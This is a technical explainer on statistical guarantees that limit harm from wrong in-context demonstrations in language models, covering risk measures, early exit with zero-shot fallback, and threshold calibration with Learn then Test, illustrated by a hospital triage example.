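The system's overall accuracy is two points better than zero-shot, but its accuracy on corrupted prompts is six points worse. With a tolerance of 0.05, the system passes if the hospital promised to limit the signed risk over all prompts. It fails if the hospital promised to limit the clipped risk (0.055) or the signed risk on corrupted prompts (0.06).

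Whether that is acceptable depends on which patients' prompts are corrupted. If corruption is random across patients, they all face the same slightly favourable odds. If it is confined to one ward with a badly labelled set of examples, that ward's patients bear the losses while patients elsewhere get the gains.

The signed promise could hide a good deal more than this. The overall risk is

R = (1 − π) · R_clean + π · R_corrupted,

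so with the same ten-point gain on clean prompts, R stays within 0.05 until R_corrupted exceeds 0.20. The hospital could lose 20 points of accuracy on corrupted prompts and keep its promise.

Clipping reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it. Clipped losses are never negative, so clean prompts cannot offset harm on corrupted ones, and the corrupted group's clipped risk is at most ε/π. With ε = 0.05 and π = 0.5, that limit is 0.10, twice the tolerance. If only 5% of prompts are corrupted, the limit is 1, which gives no protection. Wynn and colleagues also warn that, even with clipping, risk on the corrupted prompts alone is not guaranteed to stay within ε. Both promises are weakest when corruption is rare, as it probably is in a well-run hospital.

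### The average or the tail

An average loss can also be low when failures are rare but severe. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes this point about generated text, where most outputs are harmless and the harmful ones barely change the mean. It instead uses two measures from finance. Value-at-Risk at level β (VaR) is the smallest loss that at least a share β of cases do not exceed. Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) is the average loss among the worst 1 − β of cases. With β = 0.9, VaR is the loss at which the worst tenth of cases begins, and CVaR is the average loss within that tenth.

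Tail measures add little when an answer is either right or wrong. In the hospital example, demonstrations spoil 5.5% of answers. The VaR is 0 at β = 0.9 and 1 at β = 0.95, so it only shows whether the spoiled share exceeds 1 − β. The CVaR at β = 0.9 is 0.055/0.1 = 0.55, which is the clipped risk divided by 1 − β.

The tail becomes informative when losses are graded, as with toxicity scores or triage errors weighted by severity. Repeated runs can also produce graded losses. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's figure for the worst-affected tenth of questions is close to a CVaR at β = 0.9, because it uses each question's change in accuracy instead of a single flip.

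Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, extend CVaR control to data that drift over time or that an adversary chooses. Their method keeps adjusting while the system is in use, and they tested it on investment portfolios and toxic model output. However, the guarantee becomes a long-run one, that the CVaR of the losses that have actually occurred will approach the target. This gives little assurance to a hospital worried about its first hundred patients.

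### Prompt Risk Control

Prompt Risk Control, a method from Zollo and colleagues, can limit any of these measures. The user supplies a set of candidate prompts, which may differ in their instructions and demonstrations, along with a loss, a risk measure, a limit α and a failure probability δ. The procedure runs the model with each candidate on validation examples, computes an upper bound on the candidate's risk, and keeps the candidates whose bound is below α. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt it keeps has a true risk of at most α. Because this guarantee covers all the kept prompts at once, the user can use the same data to pick whichever does best on some other measure. If no candidate passes, the user has to improve the model or relax the limit.

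The method uses Learn then Test to control the mean loss. For tail measures, it bounds the whole quantile curve and uses that to bound the VaR or CVaR. It can also limit dispersion, meaning how unevenly losses fall on different people. Measures of dispersion include the difference in median loss between two groups and the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same loss.

In a chatbot experiment, Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts on 3,500 user queries. They required 95% confidence that the 92.5% quantile of toxicity scores was at most 0.05. On new data, the prompt with the highest average helpfulness exceeded this limit, while the most helpful prompt that had met the requirement stayed within it. This guarantee does not limit how toxic the remaining 7.5% of replies can be.

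When the Gini coefficient was used to choose prompts for summarising patients' medical questions, quality became more even but somewhat worse on average. Evenness is a poor goal by itself, because a prompt that serves everyone equally badly has a Gini coefficient of zero. A user who cares about evenness therefore also needs a limit on the average loss. The coefficient also doesn't work with signed excess loss, because it measures how a total loss is divided, and in the hospital example that total is negative.

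Prompt Risk Control (2024) protects a developer who is choosing from a fixed list of candidate prompts. It doesn't cover a nurse who later adds her own example, because the resulting prompt wasn't on the list. Wynn and colleagues' threshold is meant for that case, since their calibration set is a sample of prompts with different demonstrations. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) doesn't need a fixed list. It searches for new prompts for models that screen out attacks and leaks, and certifies the result.

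### A limit for each group

A marginal promise limits the average risk over all prompts, while a group-conditional promise limits the risk in each group separately, for example R_clean ≤ ε and R_corrupted ≤ ε. Besides being fairer, a group-conditional promise still holds when the corrupted share changes, as long as the distribution of prompts within each group stays the same. It also keeps the overall risk within ε for any value of π, because the overall risk is a weighted average of the group risks. A marginal promise is not guaranteed to hold if the corrupted share changes.

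Salem and colleagues apply group limits to questions arranged in a tree, with all questions at the top, subject areas below, and levels of difficulty within each subject. Each group with at least 30 calibration examples gets its own threshold. The model applies the threshold of the most specific group a question belongs to, and tries a broader group if that threshold doesn't permit an answer. To make all the limits hold at once, the method divides δ by the number of groups, so each group has to pass a stricter test.

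On the science questions of ARC Challenge, a single threshold for all groups broke the 10% error limit in about 11% of trials, and in as much as 47% when the mix of groups changed after calibration. Group thresholds broke it in none of 500 trials for the two more accurate models, but those models then answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer of the questions. The version that produced these results also has a slightly weaker guarantee than the one with the exact proof, because it holds only up to an error term that Salem and colleagues put below 0.01 on average and at about 0.34 in the worst case.

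This approach requires knowing each question's group when answering it. Nobody knows this for corrupted demonstrations, which is why Wynn and colleagues say they cannot treat the two groups separately. A partial solution is to keep a single threshold for all prompts but accept it only if it passes separately on the clean and the corrupted calibration prompts. Someone then has to check the demonstrations in the calibration set and record which prompts contain errors, without correcting them, but later prompts need no such check. Because the threshold has to suit the worse-off group, the system will ignore good demonstrations more often. On some tasks, Wynn and colleagues found that a threshold could protect corrupted prompts or preserve the gains on clean ones, but not both.

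A group can also come from the system's own behaviour, which makes it easy to identify. Ringel, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control*, study models that read an input piece by piece and stop once they are confident. They define the accuracy gap as the share of cases in which the model would have been right after reading everything but is wrong because it stopped early. A marginal limit on this gap lets a model do badly on the inputs where it stops soonest, provided it does well on the others. Their stricter promise is

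P( R^≤t ≤ α for all t ≥ t₀ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where R^≤t is the accuracy gap among the inputs on which the model had stopped by step t, and t₀ is the first step at which it ever stops. The marginal promise is the special case in which t is the last step.

Ringel and colleagues tested both promises on multiple-choice questions about long texts, which they fed to the language model Vicuna-13B in ten parts. With a limit of 10%, the marginal method kept the overall gap within the limit but tended to exceed it among questions where it stopped early. The conditional method stayed within the limit throughout, but it stopped after 83% of the text on average, compared with 48% for the marginal method.

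The stricter guarantee doesn't always mean stopping later. On two of five sensor and image datasets, the marginal method exceeded the limit among the earliest fifth of stops. The gap was 17.1% on one of these, a crop classification dataset. The conditional method reduced that gap to 5.7% and stopped sooner on average, because it can use a different threshold at each step.

Jazbec and colleagues suggest, as future work, a similar limit for exits from a network's layers. It would help users of corrupted prompts only if those prompts tended to exit at particular layers. It would also need to use the zero-shot answer as its baseline, because Ringel and colleagues compare the early answer with the answer after the full text, and a misleading text can make both answers wrong.

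A limit for each exact stopping time or each individual input would be stricter, but Ringel and colleagues note that no useful stopping rule can guarantee one without unrealistic assumptions about the data. Assurance about a particular answer requires a different tool, such as a certificate that the answer stays the same when a few demonstrations change.

Users can combine several promises, such as a limit on overall signed risk and another on risk in the corrupted group, if the tests account for the number of limits. For the hospital, the limit on the corrupted group matters most because it is the only promise in the example that directly concerns the patients affected by bad demonstrations.

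| Formulation | What it promises | What it needs | Whom it can leave unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the full model | Exiting early costs little compared with the last layer | Calibration prompts; no right answers if agreement is enough | Anyone whose prompt misleads the full model |
| Absolute error rate | At most a share α of the answers given are wrong | Right answers, and usually the option to decline | People whose questions go unanswered; groups with above-average error |
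| Signed excess loss, all prompts | Average accuracy at most ε below zero-shot | Right answers and a zero-shot run | People with corrupted prompts, if others gain; everyone, if zero-shot is poor |
| Clipped excess loss, all prompts | At most a share ε of answers change from right to wrong | The same, plus repeatable answers | A small group that suffers most of the changes |
| VaR at level β | A share β of cases have a loss within the limit | A loss with degrees | The worst 1 − β of cases, however bad |
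| CVaR at level β | The average loss in the worst 1 − β of cases is within the limit | A loss with degrees and enough data on rare cases | The very worst cases within that tail |
| Dispersion | Losses fall evenly, or differ little between groups | Non-negative losses for the Gini coefficient; group labels for differences | Everyone, if all do equally badly |
| Accuracy gap by stopping time | The limit holds among all inputs stopped by any step t | Right answers and enough early stops | Late stops; anyone whom the full input misleads |
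| Excess loss in each group | Clean and corrupted prompts each stay within ε | Group labels in the calibration set and enough prompts per group | Smaller groups within a group |

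## Building a model that can stop early or ignore its demonstrations

To meet this kind of guarantee, Wynn and colleagues adjust how many layers the model uses before it answers. A language model passes its prompt through a series of layers (32 in the Llama models they used for classification), and wrong demonstrations tend to do most of their harm in the later ones.

### Where wrong demonstrations do their damage

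Halawi and colleagues tested eleven models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, including three trained to follow instructions. They used 14 text classification datasets and built 1,000 prompts for each model and dataset, with up to 40 demonstrations for most models. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate with permuted labels than with correct ones. The gap was 15 points with random labels and 12 points when half the labels were correct. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the label prescribed by the permutation about twice as often with 40 demonstrations as with none, which shows that it was copying the false rule and not only making random errors.

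They decoded an answer from every layer to find where these errors arise. Normally the network decodes only the last layer's hidden state, which is the list of numbers it holds for the current position in the text. A matrix called the unembedding turns that state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The "logit lens" applies the same matrix to an earlier layer's hidden state, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there.

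In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and permuted labels. After a point called the critical layer, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with permuted ones, a decline called overthinking. The split came between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B. On all 14 datasets, Llama-2-7B did better with permuted labels when stopped after layer 19 than when run in full.

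The benefit of stopping early varies a lot between models. The table gives average accuracy over the 14 datasets with either the late layers or only their attention heads switched off. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier words to the current position.

| Model | Permuted labels, full model | Permuted, no late layers | Permuted, no late heads | Correct labels, full model | Correct, no late layers |
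|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

GPT-J gained ten points, but GPT-NeoX gained less than one, which is within the standard error of about 1.5 points. The wording of the prompt matters too. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 prompt formats for one film-review task, and accuracy rose and then fell in only ten when the demonstrations were wrong.

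In GPT-J, switching off the late attention heads had almost the same effect as switching off the whole late layers. Halawi and colleagues therefore looked for "false induction heads", which have three properties. They attend to the labels of earlier demonstrations, they favour demonstrations from the same class as the new input, and they raise the probability of the labels they attend to. For the first two properties, they scored each head by

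(attention to labels of same-class demonstrations) − (attention to the other labels) / (K − 1),

where K is the number of classes. They computed the scores on a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals, then set the output of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads to zero. Over the 14 real datasets, this shrank the gap between correct and permuted labels by an average of 38.9% and cost 1.3 points of accuracy with correct labels. Removing five random heads did little. The heads evidently copy labels on many tasks, but about 60% of the gap remained, so they account for only part of the harm.

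### Tests on newer models

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters use the labels in a prompt. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the label that follows it. About ninety heads in the upper layers then match the new sentence's class against these records and copy out the matching labels. Most of the copying happens in layers 21 to 29 of 36, which is consistent with the idea that labels take effect late.

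Removing the most influential copying head in Qwen3-4B cut the odds in favour of the right label by only about 9%, while removing twenty together roughly halved them. This doesn't fit the idea that only a handful of heads cause the copying. The prompts had correct labels, so removing heads to block false labels would also block useful ones.

Gao and Gao also swapped meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", in Qwen3 models of four sizes. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, was about evenly split between the swapped label and the true one. The 8-billion-parameter model favoured the swapped label by a factor of nearly three. A larger model may therefore need more protection from demonstrations that consistently follow a false rule.

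In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Gemma-2 9B sums with answers that were one too high, such as 1+1=3. After 16 examples, the model followed the false rule 86% of the time. When they replaced the outputs of six attention heads in later layers with the outputs those heads produce for ordinary sums, the model added correctly every time. This suggests that the model works out the true sum first and adds the extra one later.

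In Liu's tests with one-sided labels, the right answer could be decoded almost 100% of the time in layers 9 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B, but never by layer 14. However, Liu scored only one class, so a general bias towards that label in the middle layers would give the same result. In a more convincing second experiment, Liu copied attention activity from a run with balanced labels into the one-sided run, and changing five layers recovered 89% of the lost probability. In Pythia-1B, though, setting the most influential heads to zero did not help and lowered accuracy with balanced labels.

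Early exit helps less when the model can't do the task without demonstrations. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on tasks such as working out which arithmetic operation a set of examples uses. One wrong demonstration among as many as eight lowered accuracy by 16 points on average. Both the right rule and the wrong one were detectable by the middle layers, but confidence in either rule's decoded answer stayed near zero until late in the network. Exiting early would therefore not have given a good answer, and the zero-shot answer was no better than chance. Masking a few attention heads gave relative accuracy gains of up to 11% in Llama-3.2-3B but less than 2% in Qwen3-4B.

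*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that the heads that matter under corrupted demonstrations are in early-to-middle layers, where the model is still gathering information from the examples. The damage may therefore begin well before it appears in the decoded answer.

Given these differences, no single safe layer or list of heads to delete will work for every model. Wynn and colleagues instead let the depth vary from prompt to prompt.

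### Exiting at the first confident layer

For a classification task, early exit works as follows.

1. The network runs the whole prompt, including the demonstrations, through layer l and produces a hidden state at the position where the answer should appear.
2. The unembedding turns the hidden state into scores, and the system keeps only those for the K allowed labels.
3. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities pₗ(k | x, c), which add up to 1.
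4. The highest of these probabilities is the layer's confidence, Cₗ.
5. If Cₗ ≥ λ, the system answers with the most probable label and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise it goes on to the next layer.

The system also needs a rule for inputs on which no layer reaches λ. CALM, the early-exit system of Schuster and colleagues, then uses the last layer's answer, which wrong demonstrations may have corrupted. Wynn and colleagues' zero-shot fallback avoids this by running the question through all the layers again without the demonstrations.

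Suppose a patient's message should get the label "routine", and the model gives that label when it sees no demonstrations. The demonstrations in the prompt wrongly mark similar messages as urgent. The table shows made-up probabilities for a network with four layers.

| Layer | Urgent | Soon | Routine | Most probable label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Routine | 0.40 |
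| 2 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 | Routine | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.42 | Urgent | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.14 | Urgent | 0.80 |

With λ = 0.6, the model exits at layer 2 and correctly answers "routine", so the excess loss is 0. With λ = 0.7, it continues to layer 4 and answers "urgent", so the excess loss is +1. The stricter threshold does worse because the false labels have taken effect by the time the model's confidence reaches 0.7. With λ = 0.9, no layer reaches the threshold, so the model falls back on its zero-shot answer, which is correct. Harm can therefore rise and then fall as λ increases, so the method for choosing λ can't rely on a higher threshold always being safer.

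A threshold that no layer can reach gives exactly the zero-shot baseline. Probabilities never exceed 1, so with λ = 1.01 every prompt falls back and ȳ_λ(x, c) = ŷ(x). The excess loss is then

ℓ_c(λ) = ℓ(ŷ(x), y) − ℓ(ŷ(x), y) = 0

for every prompt, whatever its demonstrations contain. The signed and clipped risks are both zero, on clean and corrupted prompts alike, as long as the zero-shot answer is repeatable. Because this follows from how the system works, a user who finds no other acceptable threshold can use this one without testing it. The price is losing all the benefit of good demonstrations.

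### Design choices

Wynn and colleagues tested classification on two ordinary Llama models and two LayerSkip versions. LayerSkip gives a model additional pre-training to improve the answers its intermediate layers produce, though the ordinary models could exit early without it. For answers of several words, they used T5-Large with CALM's method, which lets the model exit at a different layer for each token (a word or part of a word).

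They allow exits only in the second half of the layers, from layer 16 of 32. Earlier layers often gave wrong answers with high confidence, which a confidence threshold can't filter out. With exits allowed anywhere, they found no threshold that let the model stop early without losing accuracy. They chose the halfway point empirically because it worked on their tasks, and they warn that other applications may need a different one. It also leaves a fairly narrow window for stopping early in Llama-2-7B, where Halawi and colleagues saw correct and permuted labels diverge between layers 13 and 17.

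The next adjustment, contextual calibration (unrelated to the calibration set), balances the label probabilities to correct for a model's general lean towards some labels. On a paraphrase task, for example, Halawi and colleagues found that a model tended to give "True" a higher probability than "False" whichever was correct. Without a correction, a layer could reach λ because of that lean rather than the input. Wynn and colleagues needed the adjustment to stabilise accuracy and confidence across layers. Halawi and colleagues' version compares each label's probability with its typical value over the dataset and assumes that all classes are equally common, so it would need changing for a hospital where few patients are urgent.

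Wynn and colleagues also replaced the real labels with unrelated words, because the models had apparently memorised many of the public datasets. In the news task, they instructed the model to output "river" for world news, "stone" for sports, "cloud" for business and "chair" for science and technology. With the original labels, zero-shot answers were often at least as good as answers with correct demonstrations, which would have left little benefit for the method to preserve. Memorisation is less of a concern for a hospital using its own private notes.

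Substitute labels might, however, change the overthinking that early exit relies on. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", wrong demonstrations still caused overthinking, but stopping early was no longer more accurate than guessing. Their prompt did not explain what A and B meant. Wynn and colleagues' prompts do explain their substitute labels, so the model can in principle find the right answer without relying on the demonstrations.

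For the confidence score, they compared the highest probability, the difference between the two highest probabilities, and entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. The same λ gave different risks under different measures, but risk control worked equally well with all three. They ran this comparison on a hate-speech task with only two labels, which weakens the evidence because the three measures then always rank the layers in the same order. If the higher probability is p, the difference is 2p − 1, and entropy falls as p rises above one half, so any threshold on one measure has an equivalent on the others. With three or more labels, the measures can rank the layers differently, so users should compare them again.

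Answers with several tokens need one more rule, because each token can exit at a different layer and some may never reach λ. Wynn and colleagues compared three rules on SQuAD v2.0, a set of questions about short passages, some of which contain a plausible wrong answer instead of the right one.

| The system falls back on zero-shot if | How often it falls back |
|---|---|
| All tokens fail to reach λ at any layer | 1–2% of answerable questions, 2–3% of unanswerable ones |
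| Any token fails to reach λ at any layer | 100% for every λ above 0 |
| Average confidence over the tokens is below λ | About 80% at λ = 0.1, 96% at 0.2, 99% from 0.3 to 0.5, 100% above that |

The "any" rule always discards the passage, and the "average" rule nearly always does. Wynn and colleagues chose the "all" rule because its fallback rate was closest to the share of questions on which zero-shot did better. At λ = 0.5, zero-shot did better on about 2.5% of the answerable questions and 20% of the unanswerable ones. The "all" rule falls back at close to the right rate on answerable questions but far too rarely on unanswerable ones, so most of the unanswerable questions that would benefit from falling back keep the worse answer.

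The "all" rule is also likely to work badly for long answers, since one confident token prevents the fallback. A harmful paragraph could pass because the model had high confidence in a single word. Wynn and colleagues suggest that averaging may be better for longer text, but a user would have to find a version of averaging that doesn't fall back almost all the time.

### The extra run and access to the layers

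Exiting early saves computation, but falling back requires an extra run, because the model has already processed the full prompt through every layer and has to start again without the demonstrations. The second prompt is usually much shorter. If the instruction has 50 tokens, the question 100 and each of eight demonstrations 100, the full prompt has 950 tokens and the zero-shot prompt 150. If computation is roughly proportional to length, a fallback adds about 16%, and if 30% of prompts fall back, the average increase is about 5% of a full run. Wynn and colleagues measure their savings in layers and give no figure for this extra computation. A user who can't accept the delay can run both prompts at once, but this adds the zero-shot run every time.

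Calibration always requires both runs, but for classification a user doesn't have to repeat them for each threshold. The user can record the most probable label and the confidence at each layer once, then work out where the model would have stopped for each λ.

Early exit also requires access to the hidden states and the unembedding. Anyone running an open-weight model has this access, and so does the provider of a closed model. A hospital that uses a closed model over the internet usually gets only the final text, sometimes with word probabilities.

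### A simpler switch for closed models

The statistical guarantee does not depend on layers. Besides calibration prompts that match later ones, Learn then Test needs only a list of settings chosen in advance and a bounded loss for each setting on each calibration prompt. A closed model can meet these conditions with a switch between two complete answers:

use the answer with demonstrations if s(x, c) ≥ λ, and the zero-shot answer otherwise.

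Here s is any score that the user can compute without knowing the right answer, such as the probability the model assigns to the answer it gives with demonstrations. If the provider hides probabilities, s could be the share of ten repeated runs that agree on the answer. A threshold above the highest possible score again gives the zero-shot baseline, and a calibrated threshold has the same guarantee as in early exit.

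The switch may be less useful than early exit, because it can't take a right answer from a middle layer. Its score can also be misleading. In the four-layer example, the final answer is wrong with a confidence of 0.80, so a switch that uses this confidence with λ = 0.7 would make the error that early exit avoids at λ = 0.6. An alternative is to measure the model's uncertainty without demonstrations and use them only when it is unsure. This protects the answers the model is confident about, and those questions need only the short zero-shot prompt. It doesn't protect against wrong demonstrations on questions where the model is unsure, so calibration data would still be needed to check whether the overall risk is acceptable.

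A hospital could also limit the harm without reference answers, by calibrating how often the system's answer differs from the zero-shot answer on unlabelled prompts. With right-or-wrong scoring, demonstrations can only do harm when the two answers differ. If they differ on at most 5% of prompts, both the signed and the clipped risk are at most 0.05, even if every change is for the worse. However, this method counts every correction as an error, so it will reject some thresholds that improve accuracy. The same method works for early exit.

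Wynn and colleagues did not test this kind of switch, since all five of their models exit from intermediate layers. Zollo and colleagues' Prompt Risk Control doesn't need access to the layers either, but it makes one choice for all inputs. It is therefore unclear how much accuracy a user would lose by using the switch instead of early exit. A hospital could measure the switch's own performance fairly easily, because estimating the risk at every threshold requires only two stored answers, a score and a reference answer for each calibration prompt.

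## Choosing the threshold from calibration data

It is unreliable to choose λ by running the calibration prompts at many thresholds and keeping one whose average excess loss is below ε. With enough thresholds, one whose true risk is above ε will probably pass by luck. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses an extreme case in which 100 thresholds each have a true risk of 0.15, one more has a risk of zero, and ε is 0.10. With 100 calibration prompts, each bad threshold has about a 10% chance of averaging 0.10 or less. If their errors are independent, at least one bad threshold will do so more than 99.9% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, the chance of this is below 0.1%. The problem is less severe with real thresholds, because neighbouring ones give mostly the same answers to the same prompts, but it doesn't go away.

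### The procedure in order

Learn then Test, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, can be used to choose the threshold for early exit. It requires statistical evidence about each threshold, and stronger evidence when there are more thresholds to try.

1. Fix ε, δ and a grid of m thresholds. Decide how to correct for the number of tests and how to choose among the thresholds that pass.
2. Compute the excess loss of every calibration prompt at every threshold. This gives a table with n rows and m columns.
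3. Average each column and turn the average into a p-value for the hypothesis that this threshold's risk exceeds ε.
4. Apply the correction for many tests and keep the thresholds whose p-values are still low enough.
5. Choose one of these survivors. If there are none, return no threshold.

The grid of candidate values for λ has to be chosen before anyone looks at the calibration losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues often use a fine grid, with steps of 0.001 from 0 to 1, but part of it can be redundant. In a four-class task, the highest probability is never below 0.25, so every λ up to 0.25 makes the model exit at the first permitted layer.

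With probability at least 1 − δ, all the remaining thresholds have a risk of at most ε. The user can therefore use the same calibration data to choose among them, as in Zollo and colleagues' Prompt Risk Control, for example by taking the one that gives the highest accuracy or skips the most layers.

Wynn and colleagues use Learn then Test, but their paper doesn't give a value for δ, a grid or a correction for multiple testing. Anyone who wants to reproduce their thresholds would have to look for these in the published code.

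### Why the shape of the risk curve matters

A simpler method, conformal risk control, works when the loss can only fall or stay the same as λ rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues take the smallest λ for which

(n · R̂(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the calibration set and B is the largest possible loss. Adding B allows for the worst that the next prompt could bring.

To see why this works, suppose the user knew the next prompt's losses and chose the smallest threshold, λ*, that kept the average loss over all n + 1 prompts at or below ε. The next prompt is statistically no different from the other n, so its loss at λ* is at most ε on average. The real rule uses the largest possible loss for the next prompt, so its threshold is at least as high as λ*. If raising the threshold never increases the loss, the next prompt's loss at the real rule's threshold is also at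 most ε on average.

The last step fails when a model overthinks. In the four-layer example, raising λ from 0.6 to 0.7 changed the excess loss from 0 to +1. Wynn and colleagues found risk curves that both rise and fall as λ increases across many of their models and datasets. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the assumption, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever limit the user has set.

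One workaround is to replace each loss with the worst loss at that threshold or any higher one, which makes the curve monotone. In the four-layer example, the loss at λ = 0.6 would become +1, so the user would lose a good threshold because a higher one does harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues say this works well only when the loss is already nearly monotone.

Wynn and colleagues call Learn then Test the only viable option for curves like theirs. Two papers from 2026 weaken that claim. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* shows that the simple rule still works, with an allowance, if removing one calibration example barely changes the risk of the chosen threshold. The rule can become unstable when the risk curve comes close to the limit in two separate places. Aldirawi and colleagues assume a finite grid instead, and lower the limit by

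D = B · √( log(2m) / 2n ) + B / ( 2 · √( 2n · log(2m) ) ),

where B is now the width of the loss's range.

An object-detection experiment tested this with a loss that combines missed objects with a penalty for reporting too many. The uncorrected rule exceeded the limit in about 48% of random splits, which a guarantee that holds only on average can allow. The worst-loss workaround cut this rate to about 2%, but raised the number of objects reported per image from 5.1 to 12.6. Lowering the limit by D cut the rate to about 1%, with 8.7 objects reported per image.

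Neither method suits the hospital. Like the original rule, both control the risk only on average over calibration draws. The allowance D is also large because a signed loss has a range of 2. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 prompts, D is 0.113, more than twice the hospital's tolerance of 0.05. The proof requires the safest threshold, which always answers zero-shot and has a risk of 0, to meet the lowered limit of 0.05 − D. D can therefore be at most 0.05, which takes about 5,100 prompts.

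### The p-value

Each test starts from the hypothesis that the threshold λ is unsafe, meaning R(λ) > ε. A p-value is valid if, whenever that hypothesis is true, the chance of getting a value of u or lower is at most u, for every u between 0 and 1. A low p-value is therefore evidence that the threshold is acceptable, but it isn't the probability that the threshold is unsafe.

For losses between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value,

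p = min{ exp(−n · h(R̂, ε)), e · P( Bin(n, ε) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉ ) },

with

h(a, b) = a · log(a/b) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The term with h comes from an inequality by Hoeffding. The function h measures how far the observed average R̂ is below the limit ε, and is zero when the two are equal. If R̂ is above ε, the formula uses ε in its place, so the term equals 1 and gives no evidence of safety. If R̂ is below ε, the term shrinks exponentially as n grows.

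The other part comes from an inequality by Bentkus. Among all losses between 0 and 1 with the same average, a loss that is always 0 or 1 is close to the worst case. The total of n such losses follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The formula includes the probability that a coin with heads probability ε gives no more heads in n tosses than the observed total loss, rounded up. Multiplying this probability by e, about 2.72, makes the bound hold for losses between 0 and 1 as well.

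Both parts are upper bounds on the probability of getting an average as low as R̂ when the true risk is above ε. The smaller of the two is therefore also a valid upper bound, and using it requires no statistical correction.

If the loss is always 0 or 1, as the clipped loss is on a right-or-wrong task, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial probability, without the factor e. The signed loss has a third possible value, so it needs the full formula, applied after the loss is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

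### Rescaling a signed loss

Wynn and colleagues solve this by rescaling the loss and the tolerance in the same way. For a loss ℓ between a and b, they define

ℓ′ = (ℓ − a)/(b − a) and ε′ = (ε − a)/(b − a).

The new loss is between 0 and 1, so the p-value applies to it. The risk is an average of losses, so it rescales the same way: R′(λ) = (R(λ) − a)/(b − a). Since b − a is positive, R′(λ) ≤ ε′ holds exactly when R(λ) ≤ ε. So a threshold that meets the new limit with probability at least 1 − δ also meets the old one with at least that probability.

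The values of a and b must come from the definition of the loss. Using the smallest and largest losses in the calibration set would break the proof, because a later prompt's loss could fall outside that range. For excess loss on a right-or-wrong task, a = −1 and b = 1, so ℓ′ is 0 when a wrong answer is corrected, 0.5 when correctness doesn't change and 1 when a correct answer becomes wrong.

In the hospital example, where half the prompts had corrupted demonstrations, the signed risk was −0.02 and the tolerance was 0.05. After rescaling, these become 0.49 and 0.525. Suppose the calibration average equals the true risk.

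| Calibration prompts | Hoeffding part | Bentkus part | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2,000 | 0.0074 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

If the risk were slightly above the limit, an average this low would be unsurprising with 500 prompts but very unlikely with 2,000.

### Correcting for many tests

With δ = 0.05, a p-value of 0.0025 would be low enough to pass if the hospital had tested only one threshold. If it tested 100, the Bonferroni correction requires each p-value to be at most δ/100 = 0.0005, so the threshold fails. With the same calibration average, the hospital would need about 2,600 prompts for it to pass. The correction works because the chances of wrongly passing each unsafe threshold add up to at most δ. It is valid for any dependence between the p-values, but it is stricter than necessary here because neighbouring thresholds behave so similarly.

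Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The user sets an order in advance, tests each threshold at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can pass an unsafe threshold only if it passes the earliest unsafe one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. At the full δ, the hospital's threshold passes at n = 2,000 if every threshold before it passed too.

That condition matters when risk rises and falls with λ, because a rise in risk can end the sequence before it reaches a good threshold further along. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow several starting points and divide δ by the number of starts. With five starts, each test uses a level of 0.01. The hospital's threshold still passes at that level, as long as the sequence reaches it from one of the starts.

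| Correction | Highest p-value that passes | n = 2,000 (p = 0.0025) | n = 500 (p = 0.17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, 100 thresholds | 0.0005 | Fails | Fails |
| Fixed sequence, one start | 0.05 | Passes if all earlier ones passed | Fails |
| Fixed sequence, five starts | 0.01 | Passes if all since one of the starts passed | Fails |

A more general version, sequential graphical testing, gives each threshold its own share of δ. When a threshold passes, its share moves to neighbours the user chose in advance, making them easier to pass. This suits a user who has a good idea where the acceptable thresholds are but no single natural order for testing them.

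Some users set several risk limits, such as one for clean prompts and another for corrupted ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues compute a p-value for each limit and use the largest as the threshold's p-value. A threshold passes only if the evidence is strong enough for every limit, so users don't need to divide δ among the limits.

### What rescaling costs

Rescaling from a range of 2 to a range of 1 halves every distance, so the hospital's risk, which was 0.07 below its tolerance, is now only 0.035 below it. The number of prompts needed for a test grows roughly with the inverse square of this gap, so halving the gap can require about four times as many prompts.

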